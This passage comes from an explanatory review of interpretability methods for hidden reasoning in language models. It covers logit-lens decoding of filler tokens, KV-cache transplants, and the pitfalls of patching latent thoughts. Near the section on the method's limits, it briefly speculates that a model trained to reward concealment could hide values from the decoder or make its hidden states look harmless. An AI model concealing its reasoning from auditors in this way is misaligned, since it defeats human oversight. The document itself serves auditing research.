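To make these maps, the researchers had to know the hidden values in advance. Someone auditing a model wouldn't, so they also built a pipeline that produces a guess from the hidden states alone:

1. **Project.** Run the logit lens at every filler position in layers 30 to 60, the second half of the model, where its readouts are more reliable.
2. **Subtract the average.** At each layer and position, take each token's probability and subtract its mean probability across all the problems. This removes tokens that the format makes likely in every problem.
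3. **Sum.** Add up each token's remaining scores over all the layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
4. **Interpret.** Give the list and its scores to another language model, the judge, and have it name the hidden value.

Steps 2 and 3 give token $t$ the following score on problem $e$, where $p_e$ is the lens probability at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, and $\bar p$ is the mean over problems:

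$$\mathrm{score}_e(t) = \sum_{\ell,\,i} \big(p_e(t \mid \ell, i) - \bar p(t \mid \ell, i)\big)$$

Suppose that, at one position in the tungsten problem, the lens gives a dot a probability of 0.60 and "74" a probability of 0.05. If their averages across problems are 0.60 and 0.01, the dot scores 0 and "74" scores 0.04. If these values repeat at 20 combinations of layer and position, "74" totals 0.8 and the dot stays at 0. A number that never ranks first anywhere can therefore end up near the top of the final list.

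The subtraction doesn't always help. With ten dots as filler, it raised the success rate of one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two-fact addition from 73.8% to 82.4%. But when the filler consisted of numbers, subtraction suppressed some digits that the judge needed. Another judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, found both addends within its first ten guesses 79.1% of the time with subtraction and 90.6% without it.

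The pipeline needs no training, but it needs some context. The average requires many problems in the same format, which an auditor looking at one unusual prompt wouldn't have. For the addition tasks, the judge's instructions also specify that the model was doing a calculation and how many numbers to look for. The judge isn't given the question or the model's answer.

The results cover six of the eight task-model combinations, and only problems the model answered correctly. The first column of figures shows how often the hidden value was among the two highest-ranked numbers (or words, for the letter tasks), without using a judge. The other two columns show how often it was among the judge's first two guesses. For two-fact addition, both addends had to appear.

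| Task and model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter position, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter position, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

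When the researchers gave the judge the list from a different problem, it named the right value only about 1% of the time. So the lists contain information about the particular problem, and the judge isn't just guessing numbers common in such tasks.

### What the judge adds

In one two-fact problem, the list begins with the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "filler" and "93", and "5" is sixth. A judge with some knowledge of chemistry can infer that the model was adding the atomic numbers of boron (5) and neptunium (93). The judge could have used the names to pick both numbers out of the list, or it could have recalled the numbers from the names alone.

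Brauer and colleagues ran two controls on two-fact addition to tell these apart. One removed everything except numbers from the list. The other kept the words but replaced the true addends with random numbers from 1 to 100.

| What Sonnet receives | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| The full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Numbers only | 36.4% | 73.1% |
| Everything except the true addends | 39.2% | 28.2% |
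| No judge, top two numbers | 35.2% | 74.1% |

When the judge sees only numbers, it does about as well as taking the top two, so its whole advantage comes from the words. Removing the addends also lowers its success rate sharply. The researchers conclude that the judge chooses among numbers already in the list rather than generating them.

This is too strong for DeepSeek. With the true addends removed, Sonnet still names both of them in 39.2% of cases, slightly more often than they appear in the top two of the unedited list. It must have inferred them from the remaining context, most likely by recognizing an element and recalling its atomic number. The judge, like a probe, can therefore do part of the calculation itself. The random replacements may also have misled Sonnet, in which case it could infer the addends even more often without them. An element's name is also weak evidence that DeepSeek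 retrieved the number, because the name is in the question.

The addends are usually somewhere in the lists, though. When at least one addend is missing from the top two numbers, the list still contains the first addend in 92.5% of cases and the second in 77.0%. The second is usually the one missing from the top two, and when it is in the list, it typically ranks third. Both addends are among the top ten numbers for 76.5% of DeepSeek's correct answers, whereas ten numbers drawn at random from 1 to 100 would include both about 1% of the time. So the values are decodable, but someone without the labels would have trouble telling which of the ten are the addends.

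The equations avoid this problem because their made-up variable names give the judge no clues. The judge adds almost nothing on them, and the pipeline still finds the hidden value 82% of the time. The other numbers in the list suggest that the dots hold more than copies of the question. In the example, the given value is 50 and the later steps are 100, 79, 158 and 129. Across all the problems, the value corresponding to 79 is among the top five numbers 94.8% of the time, while the value corresponding to 50 is among them only 21.9% of the time, even though the prompt states it.

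Even here, the top number alone isn't a reliable guide, because it is the hidden value in only 55% of cases. Otherwise it is usually the next step, the 158. An auditor would get a short list of quantities from the calculation but wouldn't necessarily know what role each plays.

### Transplanting the dots

Brauer and colleagues used a KV-cache transplant to test whether DeepSeek uses what its filler positions contain. For one-fact addition, they made 500 pairs of problems that add the same number to different facts. For example, the recipient might be the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (107), and the donor Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128). They ran both problems, copied the donor's keys and values at the filler positions into the recipient's cache at every layer, and had the model answer. They left the recipient's question and the keys and values stored for it unchanged.

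They measured how the donor's answer ranked among the model's possible next tokens. With 100 dots, the transplant raised it from 96th to 11th. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of cases, and in 22% when it had answered the donor problem correctly and the recipient problem incorrectly. The effect grew with the number of dots and also appeared with counting filler.

The equation test used 409 pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but different hidden values. The donor's answer rose from 236th place to 15th. The model changed its answer in 34.7% of cases but gave the donor's answer in only 6.4%, so most of the changed answers matched neither problem.

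The most informative test restricted the transplant to particular positions. For two-fact addition with 50 dots, the researchers paired problems that shared one addend, such as tungsten plus carbon and iron plus carbon. The prompt had 53 filler positions, including the label. At 12 of them, the first addend was the top number in the lens output in more than 15% of examples for at least one layer. The researchers transplanted all 53 positions, then only those 12, then only the other 41, and did the same for the second addend.

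| What varies | Positions transplanted | Places gained by the donor's answer | Full swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First addend | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First addend | The 12 where it is readable | 65 | 4.4% |
| First addend | The other 41 | 12 | 0% |
| Second addend | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second addend | The 16 where it is readable | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second addend | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

The 12 readable positions for the first addend account for 93% of the full shift, and the 16 for the second account for 85%. This links the readout to the answer much more closely than transplanting the whole row could. If the lens had picked up leftover information that the model doesn't use, the positions it identified should have had no more effect than the rest.

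### Causal content with few full swaps

Most of these transplants don't move the donor's answer into first place, but they are good evidence that the filler content affects the output. The recipient's question doesn't change, and the dots are identical in both problems, so the donor's answer can rise in rank only because of something the model computed while processing the donor's problem.

Damage probably doesn't explain the size of the effect. If a transplant only scrambled the order of 200 plausible answers, the donor's answer would land in about 100th place on average, but it reaches 11th. A transplant from a third problem would test this directly, by showing how far the same answer rises when nothing in the transplant points to it. Brauer and colleagues don't report one, but the small effect of the other 41 positions is a partial substitute.

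The low rate of full swaps makes sense if the model can reach the answer in more than one way. DeepSeek gets 54% of one-fact problems right with no filler, so it can work directly from the question, and the transplant doesn't prevent that. The model can then still compute the original answer as well as receive the donor's, and it usually gives the original.

The answer's shift from 96th to 11th place shows that the filler's content influences the model's output, but it doesn't measure how much the model normally relies on the filler. A rank doesn't give a probability, and an answer in 11th place may still be very unlikely.

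The transplants also don't establish which value changes the model's answer. As in Liang and Pan's swaps, the predicted answer is always the donor's own, so the dots could carry either the 35 for Mozart's age or the finished sum, 128. The position test favors the addends, since it selects positions where the lens finds them, but those positions could also carry some information about the sum. Giving the two problems different numbers to add would separate these possibilities. With Mozart's age plus 20 as the donor and silicon plus 93 as the recipient, a model that uses the transplanted fact should move toward 128, and one that copies the donor's answer should move toward 55.

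How the paired runs differ matters as much as the patch itself. Baherwani and colleagues also patched filler positions in Qwen3-235B, on a task that involves counting variables in computer code, but they varied the filler instead of the problem. Animal names helped the model more than Fibonacci numbers did, and copying early-layer hidden states from runs with animal names into runs with Fibonacci numbers recovered over 90% of the difference. This recovery would be expected even without hidden reasoning, because an early hidden state contains little besides the filler word itself, so patching it is almost the same as replacing the word. Brauer and colleagues kept the filler the same and varied the problem, so their effect has to come from problem-specific content.

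### Where the method stops working

The pipeline depends on values having names. The logit lens can find 74 or Chandigarh because the vocabulary has tokens for them or their parts, but a plan, a probability distribution or an intent to deceive may have none. Brauer and colleagues suggest that a capable judge might infer such things from related words in the list. That would rely even more on the judge's own inference, which is already considerable according to the controls. In a real model, the right answer would also be unknown, so nobody could check the inference against it.

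None of the tasks gave the models an incentive to hide anything, and all of them divided cleanly into parts. The researchers present their results as evidence about problems of this kind and leave open whether a model could learn to evade the decoder. Training that rewarded concealment could push a model to store values in directions that the output layer doesn't read, or to make its hidden states look like those of harmless text.

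The decoding and the transplants used compressed versions of the models, with most weights stored in four bits. A less compressed DeepSeek gave similar readouts on two-fact addition, but the transplants haven't been repeated on it. The transplants were done only on DeepSeek, so the evidence that Kimi K2 uses the decoded values is weaker.

Every step after the behavioral test requires the model's hidden states. For a model with open weights, these steps take three or four large GPUs and about 50 megabytes of stored states per problem. The Gemini and Claude models in which Greenblatt first reported the gains are closed, so only their developers can check whether the same values appear at those models' filler positions.

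## What a positive or negative patching result does and does not show

Patching a value may leave the answer unchanged even though the model uses that value, or produce the predicted answer even though the model doesn't normally use it. Both kinds of misleading result have known causes, and there are ways to check for most of these causes.

### Why an answer may survive a patch

Suppose a researcher changes a stored 8 to a 9 and the model still answers 16. The model may store a second 8 elsewhere, as CODI seems to at the question's positions. It may also have a backup component that stays inactive until another component fails. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues, who found that such backups can hide the effect of removing a component from a large language model.

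A duplicate is active in every run, so patching both copies at once should change the answer. A backup becomes active only when another component's output is missing or abnormal. Zeroing a thought may therefore trigger a backup, while replacing it with a normal thought from another problem may not. If replacing the thought this way changes the answers but removing it doesn't, the model may have a backup, or it may be able to answer from the question alone.

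The most obvious second source of a value is the question, because later layers can still attend to the 3 and the 5 after a patch and add them again. Cywiński and colleagues prevented this by averaging the numbers out of the prompt's activations, and Liang and Pan did so by blocking attention. If the question is left intact, an unchanged answer shows only that the patched thought doesn't override it.

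An edit can also miss the part of the state that the model uses. Suppose two entries of a hidden state both hold a sum, but the next layer reads only the second. A probe can recover the sum perfectly from the first entry alone. Editing the state along that probe's direction then changes the probe's output but not the model's answer. Replacing the whole vector changes both entries, so it is worth trying before concluding that the model doesn't use the sum.

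### States that the model never produces

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined how a successful patch can mislead. Replacing part of a state can create a combination that never occurs in a normal run. For example, suppose a model's normal states all lie within 1 unit of (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside that region, 1.41 units from the center. They proved that this can happen when the region of normal states has any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common intervention methods on real models, and all three produced states distributed differently from normal ones.

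Such a state is often harmless. If the next weight matrix maps the unusual part to zero, the rest of the computation is unchanged. The state becomes a problem when it activates a route that is inactive in normal runs.

Grant and colleagues built a small network that puts an input in class A if any of three hidden units is active, and in class B otherwise. Normal class-A inputs activate the first or second unit. They took the average difference between the class-A and class-B states and added it to two class-B states. Both switched to class A as predicted, but the second did so only through the third unit, which no normal input activates. That second switch doesn't show how the network normally assigns inputs to class A.

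Averaging can also cause a false negative. In the same example, the average of the two class-A states activates none of the three units, so the network would put it in class B. Cywiński and colleagues patched averaged thoughts into CODI, but their same-value averages left accuracy unchanged, so averaging probably didn't affect their results. A complete thought from a single donor is a state the model does produce, but patching it in can still create a combination the model wouldn't normally encounter, such as a stored 9 next to a question that implies 8.

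A patch can also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. When Grant and colleagues added a context signal and a third class, C, to their network, the same patched state produced A at some signal levels and C at others. They recommend reporting how far patched states are from normal ones and repeating the patch in different contexts. These checks reduce the risk of missing such a change but can't eliminate it, because nobody can test every context.

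Patching can put the model in an unusual state, and whether that matters depends on the claim being tested. An effect through a normally inactive pathway is enough to show that a thought can affect the answer. But a claim about how the model ordinarily reaches its answers needs evidence from states that ordinarily occur.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues showed how a patch can activate a silent route by changing a state along a single direction. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patch replaces the recipient's component along $v$ with the donor's:

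$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{recipient}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{donor}} - v \cdot h_{\text{recipient}})\,v$$

Their toy network copies its input $x$ to its output. The hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second entry plus the third. The third entry carries $x$ to the output. The first varies with $x$ but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

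Suppose the recipient has $x = 1$ and the donor has $x = 5$. Patching the third entry changes the output to 5, as expected. Patching along an equal mix of the first two entries, $(1/\sqrt{2}, 1/\sqrt{2}, 0)$, changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the first entry differs between the two inputs, and the patch copies some of that difference into the second entry, which affects the output. In normal runs neither of these entries contributes to the output, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from this patch that the network sends $x$ to the output through this direction.

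Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The task is to finish a sentence in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. The right completion is "Mary", and the model uses the order of the names to find it. The researchers looked for a direction that encodes this order by adjusting a candidate direction until patching along it had the intended effect. They did this in the residual stream and in the hidden units of one layer's MLP, a small network inside each transformer layer. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributed little to the task.

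The MLP has 3,072 hidden units, but its output has only 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state do not affect the output. These dimensions form the null space of the output matrix. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, where 100% means no preference on average and more than 100% means a preference for the wrong name.

| Patch | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
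|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP state slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but replacing one direction within it removed nearly half of that preference. Most of the direction's effect disappeared without its null-space part, which can't affect the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a genuine representation of the names' order.

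Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that normal states vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a direction that tracks a real feature usually has a null-space part too. To show that the test can reject a good direction, they applied it to the toy network's third entry. Removing the null-space part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

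This result depends on leaving the vector at its shorter length. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the patched state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and returns the output to 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it eliminates the loss. Rescaling also eliminates the loss for the misleading direction, because a network with a single output has only one direction left after the null space is removed. So the toy network can't show whether the test distinguishes good directions from bad ones.

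Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. The corresponding figure in their own earlier work was around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a component can matter if patching it removes half the preference, even when that alone doesn't change the answer. On either view, the MLP patch is poor evidence that the model normally gets the names' order from that layer.

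Replacing a whole latent thought avoids this problem because it doesn't single out a direction. Editing only the part that encodes an 8 could cause it, especially if the researcher found the direction by searching for one that changes the answer. Researchers can check for this by also patching the whole thought. If patching the direction changes the answer but patching the whole thought doesn't, the direction's effect is suspect.

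### Removing, restoring and amplifying thoughts

Aswal and colleagues ran three kinds of intervention on the Coconut and CODI models and controls whose readouts they had compared. First, they removed the thoughts at test time. The table gives accuracy before and after removal on the ProsQA puzzles and on GSM8k.

| Model | Puzzles, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
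| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% | 33.2% → 12.1% |
| Coconut, mixed schedule | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% | 51.7% → 49.4% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% | 26.8% → 3.9% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% | 44.6% → 23.5% |

Removing the latent thoughts didn't change any Llama-based model's score on the puzzles. On arithmetic, most models got much worse, but the drop may exaggerate how much the thoughts contribute. Coconut with GPT-2 fell to 7.7%, below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 scored when trained to answer immediately, so some of the drop probably comes from the unfamiliar format.

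Removing the thoughts of the mixed-schedule model based on GPT-2 raised its accuracy by 8 points, so the thoughts clearly affected its answers, but for the worse. Someone who checks only whether removal lowers accuracy would miss this effect.

The second intervention, causal tracing, is the source of their recovery scores. The clean run answers one problem, the corrupted run answers a partner problem, and the patched run answers the partner problem with some hidden states from the clean run. For each token of the answer, Aswal and colleagues measured how far the model's probabilities were from those of the clean run, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and averaged the results:

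$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{clean} \,\|\, \text{patched})}{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{clean} \,\|\, \text{corrupted})}$$

If the average divergence falls from 4 to 1, recovery is 0.75. A recovery of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean output, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative recovery means it made the output less like the clean one. Recovery doesn't show which value in the state was responsible.

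On the puzzles, restoring GPT-2's thoughts produced no recovery, while restoring the question's positions produced a lot. Aswal and colleagues did find small effects at the thought positions when they patched only the output of the attention heads or the MLPs.

Removal and tracing can also give conflicting results on arithmetic. Coconut with Llama lost 21 points without its thoughts, but restoring all of them recovered little of the clean output. The partner question was still present during tracing, so the model may have kept relying on it. Or it may need the latent positions to be filled but depend little on what the vectors contain. CODI with Llama also lost 21 points, but restoring its thoughts recovered much of the clean output.

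The third intervention tests whether thoughts can affect an answer when their normal influence is too weak to detect. Aswal and colleagues calculated which small changes to each thought would most affect the model's loss, and collected the main directions into a subspace. They then split the thought $h$ into a part inside that subspace, $h_B$, and a remainder, $h_\perp$, and replaced it with

$$h_\perp + \alpha h_B$$

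Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the sensitive part, and values above 1 amplify it by up to 100 times. The control was to scale a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

On the puzzles, removing the sensitive part from the GPT-2 models' thoughts did not affect accuracy, but strongly amplifying that part changed the Coconut and pause-token models' answers significantly more often than amplifying random directions. On arithmetic, removing the sensitive part lowered accuracy in every model and removing a random part did not, but amplifying either part changed answers about equally often. The removal result is therefore better evidence than the amplification result that the sensitive directions matter for arithmetic.

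The random control is stricter for Coconut than for the pause-token model. On the puzzles, Coconut's sensitive subspace had about 12 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions and held 2.6% of the thought's length. A random subspace of that size would typically hold about 12%, so applying the same multiplier changes the thought more in the control. For the pause-token model, the sensitive subspace held 35% of the length, compared with about 14% for a random one, so some of the sensitive subspace's larger effect may come from the larger change.

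Suppose the question raises the right answer's score by 5 relative to the wrong answer's, and the thought lowers it by 0.1. The right answer leads by 4.9, so the model answers correctly. Removing the thought increases the lead to 5, and replacing it with one that adds 0.1 increases the lead to 5.1, so neither changes the answer. But multiplying the original thought's contribution by 100 makes it −10, which puts the right answer 5 behind, so the model answers incorrectly.

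This is why Aswal and colleagues call the influence of thoughts graded. They object to classifying thoughts as either used or bypassed, because a model may reach its answer another way when its thoughts are missing, and because even a weak effect counts as influence. The small effects in the attention and MLP patches support this view. But amplification by 100 creates states that the model wouldn't normally produce, as they acknowledge. The amplified result shows that the thoughts can shift the answer, not that they ordinarily help determine it, and it doesn't identify any decoded category as the cause.

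### Influence that differs between steps

An average over all the latent steps can hide one that matters. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* zeroed six latent steps, one at a time, in Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama and a four-billion-parameter Qwen. It measured the flip rate, the share of problems on which the answer changed.

Flip rates varied between steps, and several models were most sensitive to a step in the middle. Several models had flip rates of 10% to 20% or more on GSM8k, while most rates were below 10% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI with the same base model, and stronger base models were less sensitive. A failed patch at the fourth thought is therefore weak evidence about the third, and results from one model may not hold for another.

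Zero is an artificial value for a latent thought, so some of the variation between steps may reflect how well each step tolerates unusual input. The flip rate also counts every changed answer, whether or not the change was predictable. It helps locate sensitive steps but doesn't show what information they carry.

The experiment also measured how changing one step affected the answer the model would give at each later step. In models that wrote out their reasoning, most of the effect passed to the next step. In latent models, it often skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went directly from an early step to the last. Restoring the next thought to its original value may therefore not cancel a patch, because the patched thought can still affect later steps directly.

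When a model appears to settle on an answer depends on the readout. On yes-or-no questions, a readout that scored the two answers in the model's usual answer format strongly favored one from the first steps. Another readout, which used a separate prompt to decode each hidden state, showed substantial support for both answers until the last step.

### Editing one branch of a search

The idea that Coconut's thoughts hold several search paths at once also has a theoretical basis. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) describes how a two-layer transformer could search a graph by storing a weighted sum of the vectors of all the nodes it has reached. In trained models, the thoughts were more similar to the vectors of reachable nodes than to those of distant ones, and most similar to those of nodes at the search frontier. If the model uses this sum, removing one node's vector from it should affect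 the search along that node's branch.

*Read, Replace, Never Rewrite* (Ștefănescu, 2026) tested this prediction on a two-layer model trained from scratch on the same kind of task. The decoding result replicated with an AUC of 0.9979, meaning that a randomly chosen frontier node would score higher than a randomly chosen other node 99.79% of the time. The thought was also necessary, since removing it lowered performance by 42.9, presumably in percentage points of accuracy.

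Yet editing a branch had no effect, except at the final readout step. This held for every set of directions Ștefănescu had specified in advance, and also after an attempt to remove all the information about the branch that a linear classifier could find. Transplanting an entire thought made the model switch to the donor's answer when the two problems differed in structure, with a change of 91.7 on the same scale. The transplant had no effect when the problems differed only in which candidate was correct.

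Ștefănescu concludes that the thoughts carry the structure of the search and that the model determines the answer later. The transplants support this, but the failed edits are harder to interpret. The model might read the branches in a nonlinear form, or recover a deleted branch from the graph in the prompt. It might also use some other feature of the structure, in which case the decodable frontier would be a by-product. In CODI's arithmetic thoughts, by contrast, replacing a decoded value sometimes produced the answer that follows from the new value.

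These results are preliminary. Ștefănescu is the only author, and the repository's citation still has "TODO" in place of a preprint number, so a paper may not have appeared yet. Ștefănescu committed the plans to the project's repository before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose the criteria afterward but isn't an outside check on the results. The repository includes the code, a log of later changes and the result files, so other researchers can try to reproduce the results.

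### What each combination of results permits

In the table below, "necessary" means that removing the thoughts lowers accuracy by more than an unfamiliar format would explain. "Patchable" means that replacing the value changes the answer to the predicted one more often than control patches do. When no value can be decoded, the patch replaces the whole thought with one from a donor whose value the researcher knows from the problem. Each claim applies only to the model, task and positions tested.

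| Decodable | Necessary | Patchable | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model needs the thoughts to reach its usual accuracy and uses the decoded value in at least some of its answers. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model needs the thoughts, and they contain the value, but the value may not be the part it needs. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The model can use the value when it is there, and can reach the same accuracy without the thoughts. |
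| Yes | No | No | The thoughts contain the value. Nothing shows that it affects the answer. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The thoughts carry information that the model uses, in a form that the readout misses. |
| No | Yes | No | The model needs something at the latent positions, but it may not be information about the problem. |
| No | No | Yes | The thoughts can influence the answer in a form that the readout misses, and the model can reach the same accuracy without them. |
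| No | No | No | These tests found no sign that the value is present or used. A different readout, or a patch that also blocks other routes, might still find one. |
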